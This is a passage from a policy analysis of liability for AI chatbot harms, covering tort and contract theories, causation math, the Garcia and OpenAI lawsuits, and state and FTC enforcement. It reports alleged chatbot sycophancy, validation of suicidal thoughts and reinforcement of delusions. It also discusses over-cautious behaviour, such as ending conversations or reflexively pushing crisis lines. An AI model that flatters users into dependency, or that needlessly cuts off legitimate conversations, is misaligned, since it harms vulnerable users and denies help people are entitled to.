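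Negligence could in principle avoid both mistakes. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is more sensitive than other liability rules to the benefits a risky activity brings to others. A court could compare the two responses, see that talking saves more lives, and hold the company liable only for skipping the training. In practice, a jury might give too little weight to the lives saved, because it would meet one bereaved family but none of the 45 survivors.

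Nobody knows how many deaths long conversations prevent or contribute to. If they prevented 12 deaths and contributed to 45, damages that led a company to end these conversations would save lives.

### Hotline referrals and ended conversations

Miers and Yeh argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* (April 2026) that any conversation about distress might later lead to a lawsuit. They predict that a cautious company will therefore have its chatbot either end the conversation or push 988, the American crisis line, even if the user never mentioned suicide.

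They argue that this can make people worse. Someone who admits to feeling hopeless and gets a phone number in reply may feel ashamed, or frustrated because they already knew the number. Others avoid crisis lines because they fear the police will come. In Question, Persuade, Refer, an established suicide prevention method, the helper builds trust before suggesting where to get help. Nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek treatment, which means many users may have nobody to turn to but a chatbot.

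Miers and Yeh draw their evidence for the prediction from social media, where companies restricted discussion of suicide under pressure from regulators. They think the restrictions drove that discussion to places with less support. A later section covers measurements of over-caution in chatbots.

As evidence of chatbots' benefits, Miers and Yeh cite a study of more than 1,000 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, in which 30 people said that it had helped them avoid suicide. In another study, 13% of respondents aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice, and more than 92% of those users found the advice helpful. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide*, which defends the argument, concedes that the Replika data are self-reported and a few years old. Surveys also exclude anyone who died. Users' finding advice helpful is weak evidence that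 it benefited them, since Claude's users rated conversations with a serious potential to distort their view of reality more favorably than average.

Miers and Yeh also overstate what the law requires, writing as though a company becomes liable for any conversation later linked to harm. California's SB 243 lets people sue over injuries that result from a violation of the law, according to a July 2026 summary by the California Assembly's privacy committee. A company that maintains a proper crisis protocol hasn't violated the protocol requirement just because a user died. The wider threat comes from ordinary negligence and product liability claims, which existed before the chatbot laws.

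Their proposed remedy is a liability shield similar to Section 230, the 1996 federal law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Techdirt explains that law as a response to *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a court ruling that exposed platforms to more liability if they tried to moderate users' posts than if they did nothing, so a careful lawyer would have told them not to try. A company that builds software to detect suicidal users could face a similar problem, because its own records might later be used to prove that it knew a user was in danger.

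A shield would remove that penalty for trying to help, but it could also protect companies that don't try. Section 230 generally protects a website whether it moderates well or badly. If chatbot makers had the same protection, the company in the example would keep its long conversations, but spending $10 million on training would no longer reduce the damages it pays. Lawmakers could limit the shield to companies that meet safety conditions, but writing those conditions and checking that companies meet them would bring back some of the regulation that Miers and Yeh want to avoid.

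The comparison with websites is also imperfect, because a chatbot's maker built the system that wrote the harmful words. In *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, the digital rights group Public Knowledge thinks Section 230 doesn't protect generative AI, though it acknowledges that others disagree and the question remains open.

Miers and Yeh also suggest public funding, which avoids this problem. They point to a Pennsylvania proposal to fund AI models that identify suicide risk among veterans. Such funding raises the reward for helping people without reducing what companies pay for harming them.

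### Polinsky and Shavell's case against product liability

Lawsuits over widely sold products may also cost more than they achieve. Polinsky and Shavell argue that liability should be credited only with the safety it adds beyond what customers and regulators already demand.

Customers can put strong pressure on companies to sell safe products, and regulators add to it. After seven people died from contaminated Tylenol capsules in 1982, the painkiller's market share fell from 35% to 5%. The juice maker Odwalla lost 90% of its sales after an *E. coli* outbreak that killed one person. Audi's American sales fell by 69% amid reports that its cars accelerated without warning, though a government study later attributed the problem to driver error.

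Polinsky and Shavell then look at industries where liability grew quickly. If lawsuits made products much safer, accidents should have fallen faster as lawsuits increased.

| Product | Change in liability | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Small private aircraft | Manufacturers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | Fatal accident rate kept falling, but more slowly than before |
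| Cars | Cases over how well cars protect people in crashes increased between 1950 and 1988 | No detectable effect on deaths |
| Vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough | Lawsuits rose from an average of two a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87 | Vaccine stayed essentially the same |

The drawbacks of liability were easier to see. In the vaccine cases, legal costs came to about $5 for every dollar of compensation, compared with about $1 in liability cases generally. The vaccine's price rose twenty-fold, and more than a million fewer preschool children received it. Sales of small aircraft fell from 17,811 in 1978 to 1,143 a decade later. One study concluded that strict liability had increased the accident rate, because pilots kept flying older and more dangerous planes.

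The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* warns of a similar effect with new technology. A new product may be safer overall than the one it replaces but cause an unfamiliar kind of injury. If courts treat unfamiliar risks more harshly, they will discourage the safer product.

Legal costs also distort prices. Polinsky and Shavell imagine a product that costs $10 to make and causes $1 of harm on average, so people should buy it if it is worth more than $11 to them. If lawsuits cost the manufacturer and the customer 40 cents each per unit, the effective price rises to $11.80. Someone who values the product at $11.50 won't buy it, and loses 50 cents of benefit.

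Liability can improve buying decisions when customers underestimate a risk, because the higher price reflects the danger. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that, under simple assumptions about demand and legal costs, this advantage outweighs the distortion only if customers underestimate the risk by more than half. Such a large error may be unusual with cars but is easier to imagine with chatbots. The user in an earlier example who estimated a one-in-five-million risk at a tenth of its real size is well past the threshold.

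Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that the studies tried to measure whether products became safer when American courts moved from negligence towards liability for defective products, and that none examined a world in which customers couldn't sue at all. A negligence claim may already have given manufacturers most of the incentive that lawsuits can provide. If so, stricter liability would add little, but abolishing liability could still do great damage.

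They also object to treating customers, regulators and courts as separate influences. A lawsuit can uncover documents that lead to news coverage, which can then frighten customers and prompt an investigation. Without the lawsuit, pressure from customers and regulators may be weaker or come later. Defective Firestone tyres probably killed several hundred people over several years before the recall. The car study that Polinsky and Shavell cite found that liability sometimes seemed to bring safety improvements sooner. In a 1983 study, executives of large firms described liability as a bigger influence on design than regulation or reputation, but the executives also said they often couldn't tell from the law what to change.

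Goldberg and Zipursky also argue for keeping lawsuits because people should be able to hold a company accountable for wrongfully injuring them. A fine doesn't let the victim do this, and insurance often leaves large losses uncovered. In one of their examples, a man has $70,000 of losses that his insurance doesn't cover. He settles for $60,000, pays $20,000 to his lawyer and $10,000 to his insurer, and keeps $30,000. The lawsuit is an inefficient way to compensate him, but the money may matter a great deal to him.

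Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, answer that they wanted courts and legislatures to judge each kind of product separately, not to abolish liability for all widely sold products. They also point out that Goldberg and Zipursky call the case for product liability easy without discussing liability's costs or citing any study showing that it reduced accident rates.

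A hundred-fold increase in vaccine lawsuits is a large change in legal pressure, whatever the legal theory behind it, so the lack of any improvement is evidence that more lawsuits don't always make products safer. But it is weak evidence about the effects of removing liability altogether. Vaccines and aircraft are also unusual. Aircraft buyers have an obvious interest in safety, and a vaccine's maker has few alternative designs to choose from, whereas a chatbot company can change its product's behaviour in a week.

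Chatbots also lack much of what Polinsky and Shavell rely on. They accept that customers respond less when harm is infrequent, hard to trace, delayed or concealed, and harm from chatbots is often all of these except delayed. Chatbots have also spread without anything like the regulation of drugs and cars. If the new state laws work well, lawsuits will be less necessary by Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, but that reasoning doesn't support combining weak regulation with weak liability.

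### Contract instead of tort

The AI policy writer Dean Ball would let companies and their customers settle more of these questions by agreement. Suppose a bank uses an AI model that has a 1% chance each year of making a $1 million mistake. The developer could prevent the mistake for $6,000 a year, but the bank could do it for $2,000 by having an employee check the model's work. It would be sensible for them to agree that the bank will do the checking and pay less for the model. A judge who automatically made the developer pay for the mistake might encourage the $6,000 solution instead.

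*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, the first part of Ball's two-part essay in Hyperdimensional from early 2025, traces American liability from the late 19th century, when contract governed most injuries from products, to the present. In that earlier period, according to Lawfare, people could generally sue a seller only if they had a contract with it. *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) ended this restriction in negligence cases. The court allowed Donald MacPherson, who had bought his car from a dealer, to sue the manufacturer after a defective wheel collapsed.

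Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks whether AI should return to a stricter system of contract or the country "can do better". In a discussion with readers there, Ball said that tort law's role should be "narrowly circumscribed by the law", because businesses everywhere already find tort law a burden. Ball doubts that liability reliably makes companies more careful and doesn't want randomly chosen judges and juries to decide highly technical questions. Ball also thinks a law limited to catastrophes wouldn't stay limited for long, because lawyers would gradually stretch the definition of catastrophe to cover ordinary harms.

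The obvious objection is that a contract binds only the people who agree to it. If a criminal uses an AI agent to empty a stranger's bank account, the stranger had no chance to bargain with the developer. Tort law covers such people because, as Lawfare notes, a company owes reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, with or without a contract. One of Ball's readers argued that refusing these victims compensation is also a policy choice, and an inefficient one, since the developer can make its product safer and the stranger can't. Another pointed out that the criminal may be unable to pay.

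Ball answered that AI safety advocates pay too much attention to uninvolved bystanders, who may be a fairly small share of victims, and that contracts can help with some harm to outsiders. For example, a developer could require its business customers to carry insurance, which would help the stranger if a business was at fault, but not if the criminal used the agent directly. Ball also accepted that contracts can't deal with catastrophes and outlined a separate proposal for those. This narrows the disagreement mainly to how much ordinary negligence law should survive.

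Contracts have problems even between a company and its own users. The bank can hire lawyers and measure the model's mistakes, but a lonely teenager clicks "agree" on terms that nobody expects them to read. American law also usually lets minors cancel their contracts. An adult who is becoming delusional can't sensibly bargain over the risk of delusion. Ball has acknowledged a place for lawsuits in some of these cases, writing in Hyperdimensional that OpenAI's strategy of releasing models and learning from their use goes together with "some number of tort lawsuits".

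### Speech, privacy and small companies

A chatbot produces words, so restricting its output can raise free-speech questions that don't arise with a product like a lawnmower. *The case for treating adults as adults*, from the American free-speech group FIRE, argues that successful lawsuits would force companies to remove anything that might upset their most vulnerable users, and that chatbots would then treat every adult as if they were on suicide watch. American courts have generally refused to hold musicians or broadcasters liable for the psychological effects of rap lyrics or violent television, even when some harm seemed foreseeable.

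But a chatbot, unlike a song, can tailor its words to one person who has just said that they plan to die. American law sometimes treats private encouragement differently from a broadcast. In 2019, the highest court in Massachusetts rejected a free-speech defence and upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had urged her boyfriend to kill himself. FIRE's objection is also weaker against a rule that makes the chatbot show a crisis number than against one that forces it to change the subject, because an adult who is shown the number is still free to continue the conversation.

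Rules that apply only to children avoid some of this difficulty, but a company may have to check everyone's age to find out who is a child. If 50 million of its 500 million users are minors, 450 million adults may have to give up some privacy to prove their age before they can use the product normally. Crisis detection also reduces privacy, because software has to examine everyone's conversations to find the few that involve a crisis. Miers and Yeh think people confide in chatbots partly because companies rarely contact the police, and warn that mandatory reporting would make users more guarded.

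Public Knowledge opposes broad age limits because they restrict what both adults and children can say and learn. It would prefer companies to offer under-18s a safer version of the chatbot instead of excluding them. Under-18s would then keep more of the chatbot's benefits, but companies would still need to know who is under 18. The cryptographic age checks described earlier would reduce the loss of privacy, if companies use them and they work.

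Small companies have a different complaint, which is that the same compliance cost takes a larger share of their revenue. Suppose a new law costs every chatbot maker $2 million a year in testing and paperwork. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 40% for a start-up that earns $5 million. The start-up may close even if its product is safe, leaving the large company with less competition.

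The California Assembly's privacy committee recorded several such objections to SB 1119, the bill that became Adam's Law. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's duties too prescriptive and burdensome. TechNet, a technology trade group, said the bill overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network said its costs would fall disproportionately on start-ups. The final law partly addressed the last two objections by removing some of the overlap and delaying audits for smaller companies.

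Lawsuits can burden developers just as unequally. Public Knowledge calls an occasional death claim a "mere nuisance" for OpenAI, then worth $500 billion, but thinks the same claim could ruin a small team that publishes an open-source model. Such a team can't control what strangers build with its work. Public Knowledge would therefore place more responsibility on deployers, the businesses that turn a model into a product, especially if they altered the model in ways that caused the harm.

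Protecting the developer is reasonable when the deployer knows its users and can pay for its mistakes. If the deployer is judgment-proof, that protection leaves the victim with nobody to sue who can pay. When someone runs an open model on their own computer, there is no separate deployer. Small companies can also pose large risks. A companion app with five employees may have more isolated and suicidal users than a coding assistant that earns billions.

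## Whether lawsuits can reach harms that are rare and widely spread

Supporters of liability expect lawsuits to make companies more careful, while critics fear they will make companies too careful. Either effect depends on how many injured people get money from the company. An injured user, or the user's family, has to realise that the chatbot played a part, find a lawyer and get hold of the conversations. They then have to prove that the product was defective or the company careless, and that the defect or carelessness caused the injury.

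The table follows the 100 severe harms a year from the worked example through these steps. The rates are invented.

| Step | Share who get past it | Victims left, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the chatbot's role | 50% | 50 |
| Find a lawyer | 50% | 25 |
| Obtain the conversations | 80% | 20 |
| Prove a defect or carelessness | 50% | 10 |
| Prove that it caused the injury | 50% | 5 |

None of these rates is extreme, yet only five victims in 100 win, so the company bears 5% of the harm, the share used earlier. Fixing one step would at most double the number who win. If courts presumed a defect in every case, 10 victims would win, and the company would still lose money by installing its guardrail. It would break even only if every victim got past three of the four steps where half now fail. In practice, fixing a step would probably help less, because the weaker claims it let through would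 be more likely to fail later.

### The chatbot cases up to December 2026

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major test. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personalities. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reports that his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker and Google, an investor in the company, that October. She alleges that the conversations were sexually explicit and that the chatbot appeared to encourage her son after he mentioned suicidal thoughts.

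The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected what its chatbot wrote. It also argued that product liability didn't apply because the chatbot was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the main claims go ahead, including product liability and wrongful death. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design and not the ideas it expressed. She also said she wasn't prepared to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, says the claims against Google and the app's two founders also survived.

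The ruling decided only whether Garcia could sue. When a defendant asks for dismissal, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim. Conway refused in July 2025 to allow an early appeal, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In January 2026, before any trial, the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and several similar ones on undisclosed terms. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, so other judges are free to disagree with it.

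In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI, *Raine v. OpenAI*. Their law firm, Edelson (2026), says the complaint alleges that ChatGPT made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said Adam had thought about suicide before he used the chatbot, ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and he had broken its terms of use.

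Seven more suits followed on November 6, 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs sued on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated 12 cases under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. In a coordinated proceeding, each plaintiff keeps a separate claim, but one judge handles the evidence and legal questions the cases share. OpenAI supported coordination, but Adam Raine's father opposed it, perhaps because his case was the oldest and the order paused all 12 until a new judge took over.

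At a hearing on July 24, plaintiffs' lawyers said that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By December 1, the proceeding had grown to 33 coordinated cases (Focal News, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). No jury had yet decided any of them.

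In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a separate case in federal court, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his belief that people close to him were spying on him and trying to kill him. Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Adams's estate is suing in the coordinated state proceeding, and OpenAI argued that the federal case should give way to it. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the federal case on April 13, 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that he saw important differences between the cases, since the risks OpenAI knew about may differ between violence against others and suicide.

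The estate's lawyers, Hagens Berman, accurately list this as a denied motion to dismiss, but the judge decided only whether the federal case could continue alongside the state one. The ruling doesn't show that the judge thought the claims were strong.

Other plaintiffs never used the chatbot. Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven federal suits in April 2026. According to Michigan Public (2026), they allege that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's conversations after flagging her account for planning gun violence. OpenAI has acknowledged that it didn't alert the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly. Later suits, covered in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), allege that public relations officials overruled the safety team's recommendation to refer the account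 to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this.

### Noticing the harm and finding a lawyer

Garcia learned of her son's relationship with the chatbot only after his death. A parent whose child has died has a reason to search the child's phone, but an adult who lives alone may have nobody to search theirs. Someone who becomes delusional has to recover enough to recognize that the conversations may have harmed them, and someone who put off seeing a doctor because of a chatbot's advice may blame the illness or themselves. Delay can also prevent a lawsuit, because Californians generally have two years to sue over an injury or death, although a court may extend this if they couldn't reasonably have discovered the cause sooner.

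Plaintiffs in these cases rarely pay their lawyers by the hour. Hagens Berman, like most American injury firms, charges nothing unless it wins. This lets poor families sue, but it means the lawyer has to judge whether the case is worth the investment.

Suppose a law firm would spend $500,000 preparing a case with a 25% chance of success, and would keep a third of any damages. If the case involves a death and the damages would be $10 million, the firm's expected fee is about $833,000, so it takes the case. If the case involves a psychotic episode that cost someone a job and several weeks in hospital, and the damages would be $600,000, the expected fee is $50,000. The firm needs potential damages of at least $6 million to break even.

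Coordination lowers this threshold. If $400,000 of the cost is for experts and company documents that 50 cases can share, each case costs the firm $108,000, and it can afford to take any claim worth about $1.3 million or more. The firm would still have a financial reason to turn away the person with $600,000 in losses. An advocacy group, however, may accept a case that loses money if it could change the law. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe Tech Justice Law as a litigation and advocacy group, and count a dozen complaints that it had filed against OpenAI before October 2026.

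Class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many, can make small claims worth bringing, but they work best when everyone suffered in the same way. One of the October 2026 suits is a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data, a practice that may have affected each child similarly enough for a class action. Psychological injuries are much harder to group. In *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997), the US Supreme Court rejected a huge settlement class of people exposed to asbestos, partly because their exposures, illnesses and medical histories differed so much. Chatbot users differ at least as much, since no two have had the same conversations.

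### Obtaining the conversations

Those who do get a lawyer have a major advantage over most victims of hidden harms because they have a written record. Few people injured by air pollution, for example, could document their exposure so exactly. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, is suing over conversations that they say drew him into dark philosophical ideas. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that his father counted 32 appearances of the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions.

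But the record can be hard to get. Focal News reports that investigators examined Mathias's devices and that his family then went three months without information. A user may have deleted the conversations, or a family may not know the password. The company may have another copy, but it doesn't have to hand it over on request. Adams's estate alleges that OpenAI declined to give it the full history of Soelberg's chats. A murder victim's estate is in an especially weak position because the account belonged to the killer.

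Delays can also hold up a plaintiff's demands for company documents. The February order allowed the parties to keep discussing unanswered requests while the cases were on hold, but barred anyone from asking the court to force disclosure.

### Proving a defect or carelessness

The petition to coordinate the ChatGPT cases lists design choices that the plaintiffs consider dangerous, including a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, excessive agreement with the user and constant availability. The plaintiffs allege that these features made people dependent on the chatbot and that OpenAI neither tested it adequately nor warned about the danger.

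OpenAI has several answers to such claims:

- ChatGPT is a service and not a product, so the stricter rules of product liability don't apply.
- It trained ChatGPT to direct people in crisis to professional help, although it has acknowledged that the system sometimes didn't behave as intended.
- It couldn't have known what a violent user was planning and had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI made this argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.
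- The First Amendment protects it. The widow of a man killed in that shooting has asked the court to reject this defence, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

Winning the service argument could matter a lot, but it wouldn't end the litigation. Most of the plaintiffs also claim negligence, which applies to services too but requires proof of carelessness. In four of the eight cases in the original petition, the plaintiffs try to make that proof easier by arguing that OpenAI broke a law meant to protect people like them, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes. Courts can treat such a violation as evidence of negligence in itself.

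### Proving that the chatbot was the cause

The more-likely-than-not rule requires a probability above 50% that the defendant caused the harm. It works well for a car crash, where the other driver either hit the plaintiff or didn't, but badly for a product that slightly raises the risk of a harm that also happens without it.

Suppose that 100 people in a group would suffer a psychotic episode in a given year anyway, and a chatbot raises the risk by 20%. There will then be 120 episodes, 20 of them caused by the chatbot. If nothing distinguishes those 20 from the other 100, there is about a 17% chance that the chatbot caused any given person's episode. All 120 people will lose in court, even if everyone agrees that the chatbot caused 20 of the episodes.

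More generally, if the product multiplies the risk by R, and every case it causes is an additional one, the probability that it caused a particular case is

(R − 1) / R

This exceeds 50% only when R is above 2, so the product must more than double the risk. In 1995, a federal appeals court applied this test under California law to Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness that families blamed for birth defects. Plaintiffs relying on statistics alone had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk, and they couldn't.

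The next table assumes that 100 cases would happen anyway, that each case is worth $10 million, that everyone sues under strict liability, and that courts have only statistical evidence.

| Increase in risk | Total cases | Chance the product caused a given case | Harm the product causes | What the company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 17% | $200 million | $0 |
| 50% | 150 | 33% | $500 million | $0 |
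| 90% | 190 | 47% | $900 million | $0 |
| 110% | 210 | 52% | $1.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 200% | 300 | 67% | $2 billion | $3 billion |

A company whose product raises the risk by 110% pays for nearly twice the harm it causes. If it cuts the increase to 90%, it pays nothing and has no legal reason to improve the product further. Most diffuse harms are probably in the upper part of the table, because a product that more than doubled the rate of a serious illness among its users would be hard to overlook.

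A person's conversations with the chatbot can change these odds. Suppose that 60 of the 120 people had ordinary conversations about cooking and homework, while the chatbot spent weeks telling the other 60 that their delusions were true. If all 20 of the extra cases were in the second group, each person in that group would have a 33% chance of having been harmed by the chatbot. With a smaller group and more extreme conversations, the probability could pass 50%. A jury may also find a transcript persuasive for reasons that have little to do with statistics.

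Net figures can also hide some of the harm. If a chatbot prevents 30 of the original 100 episodes and causes 50 new ones, the total is still 120, but the chatbot caused 42% of them, not the 17% implied by the net increase. A study that compared users with non-users would show only the 20% increase. This matters for chatbots because they may help some people in distress while endangering others, as the previous section discussed.

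Plaintiffs' medical histories also affect their chances of winning. In a suit from July 2026, a man with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. OpenAI could argue that his illness would have caused the same crisis without the chatbot, much as it has argued about Adam Raine. The Habibs' lawyers emphasise that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. The law doesn't excuse a company because its victim was unusually fragile, but fragile users, whom chatbots may harm most often, have more trouble proving that the company was responsible.

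### Paying in proportion to the probability

Economists have long proposed replacing the 50% threshold with proportional liability, under which the company pays each victim the damages multiplied by the probability that it caused the injury. In the example with a 20% increase in risk, each of the 120 people would receive a sixth of $10 million, or about $1.67 million. The company would pay $200 million in total, which equals the harm it caused. Each reduction in the risk would lower its liability by the value of the harm prevented, with no sudden jump at 50%.

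Proportional liability works less well as compensation. The 20 people whom the chatbot harmed get a sixth of what they lost, and the other 100 get money for injuries it didn't cause, because nobody can tell which group any of them belongs to. The rule also has to apply when the probability that the chatbot caused the injury is above 50%, or the company would pay too much on average. A plaintiff with a 67% probability would therefore receive two-thirds of the damages instead of all of them, and plaintiffs' lawyers may object to that.

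A bigger difficulty is estimating the increase in risk. If the true increase were 20% but courts estimated 10%, the company would pay about $109 million instead of $200 million. If they estimated 40%, it would pay about $343 million. No study has yet measured whether any chatbot raises the risk of psychosis or suicide, or by how much.

Lawsuits would also be expensive relative to the damages they recovered. If each of the 120 claims cost the plaintiff's side $500,000, as in the earlier example, plaintiffs would spend $60 million to recover $200 million. The problem would be worse for common conditions. Suppose that a chatbot raised the rate of depression among its users by 0.1%, that 10 million users were depressed, and that the damages for each case it caused were $50,000. The company would owe about $500 million, but each depressed user's share would be only $50. It would make more sense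 to collect the money through a fine or a tax than through 10 million claims.

American courts have used versions of the idea. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women sued over a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. They couldn't identify which company had made the pills, so California's highest court let them recover from several manufacturers according to market share. The women still had to prove that the drug had injured them. Chatbot cases pose a different problem, because the user's logs normally show which company's product they used, but it is uncertain whether the product caused the harm.

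When a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of survival, courts in some states treat the lost chance as an injury and award part of the full damages for it. These cases involve one doctor and one patient, and courts can use medical studies to estimate the odds. A court that extended this approach to chatbots would have to decide who qualified for compensation, and might face claims from anyone who had become ill after using one.

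### Settlement and delay

Most plaintiffs who win compensation do so by settling before a verdict. Suppose the 20 victims in the first table who obtain their conversations all sue, and each has a 25% chance of winning $10 million. Leaving legal costs aside, each case might settle for $2.5 million. The company would then pay 20 families a total of $50 million, the same as if all 20 cases went to trial and five won. Settlement spreads the money over more families, but it doesn't necessarily raise the share of the harm that the company pays for.

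The secrecy of settlements matters more when few people have noticed the harm. The Garcia settlement's terms are undisclosed, so other families can't use them to judge what their claims might be worth. A company that expects hundreds of claims can also afford to pay generously to avoid a ruling that would help later plaintiffs. An individual family gains little from setting a precedent and, after years of litigation, has good reasons to accept the money.

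The coordinated ChatGPT cases could take years. Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026* compares them with the federal litigation over social media and young people. A court consolidated the social media cases in 2022, and the first federal trials were due in the summer of 2026. At the same pace, the first ChatGPT trial would begin around the end of 2029, and by then the model that the plaintiffs complain about will be several generations old. A few trials can still influence the remaining cases, because lawyers use test cases, or bellwethers, to learn what juries think of the evidence.

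### The harms that reach court

Five of the eight cases in the coordination petition concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The three plaintiffs who survived describe severe psychological harm. Most of the October 2026 filings also concern deaths or severe psychological harm. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced the Habib case together with suits by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say months of conversations with ChatGPT led to psychosis. Both are now recovering.

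People have also sued OpenAI over medical advice. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he suffered a major blood clot in his lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In late October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over advice about reducing the medication that controlled her seizures (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

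In all these cases, the alleged injury is severe enough to justify the cost of a lawsuit, and a lawyer can quote the conversations. A student who gradually stops seeing friends, or a worker who makes slightly worse decisions after relying on a chatbot for years, is very unlikely to sue. In total, these harms may be trivial or may outweigh the deaths, and lawsuits won't show which. The number of suits also doesn't show how common severe harm is. Fifty suits among 900 million weekly users is one for every 18 million people, but that ratio depends as much on how many injured people end up in court as on how many the product injures.

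The selection also affects which guardrails a company has reason to build. If it pays mainly for deaths that leave a damning transcript, it will concentrate on conversations about suicide and do less about dependency that develops slowly. It could also reduce its liability by keeping fewer records. Automatically deleting conversations after 30 days would protect users' privacy but leave some families without evidence to show a lawyer.

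### State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

State attorneys general can sue without an injured client. On October 14, 2026, those of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI under consumer protection laws. Florida had brought a similar suit in June, so nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims.

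According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main allegation in the October suits is that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't. To win on this point, a state has to show that the company's statements were misleading. It generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which may be the hardest step for private plaintiffs. The states also accuse OpenAI of using sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to build dependency, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

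The complaints include the more familiar allegations about suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice. They also include harms that hardly anyone would sue over alone, such as poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking. If bad tax advice cost each of a million users $100, the total would be $100 million, but no individual's claim would be worth a lawyer's time. One state could sue over all the losses in its territory.

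Penalties under these laws can be large because they often apply to each violation. Arizona allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so 17,500 of them could cost a company $175 million, the amount it saves in the worked example by leaving out its guardrail. But a deception claim penalises the company for what it said about its chatbot's safety, so it could avoid future penalties by saying less or adding an honest warning, without making the chatbot any less dangerous.

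The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can also act against practices that are unfair without being deceptive. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if its benefits don't outweigh the injury. Like the economic test for a worthwhile guardrail, this test compares the harm with what society gains from the practice. Under long-standing FTC policy, a small harm to many people can count as substantial, and so can a significant risk of concrete harm. Emotional distress alone usually isn't enough under the same policy, which could exclude some of the milder effects of chatbots.

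The agency can also demand evidence before it sues anyone. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. A subpoena isn't an accusation, and the investigation may lead to nothing. But a subpoena gives the agency access to internal records that could show a pattern across thousands of users, whereas a family that sues usually starts with one person's conversations.

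The FTC is weaker at making companies pay. It usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice unless the company has broken a specific rule or statute. More often, it obtains an order requiring the company to make specific changes, and can then seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company disobeys. A company that expects this may see little financial risk in waiting until the agency acts.

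Public enforcers also have limited staff and must choose their cases. Most attorneys general are elected, so they may prefer a case about children that voters will remember to one about a statistical rise in illness among adults. They can partly make up for the staff shortage by sharing work, as the eight states did when they used the same lawyers and repeated long passages in their complaints. But someone still has to notice the harm, and in these cases much of it first came to light through journalists, whistleblowers and private lawsuits.

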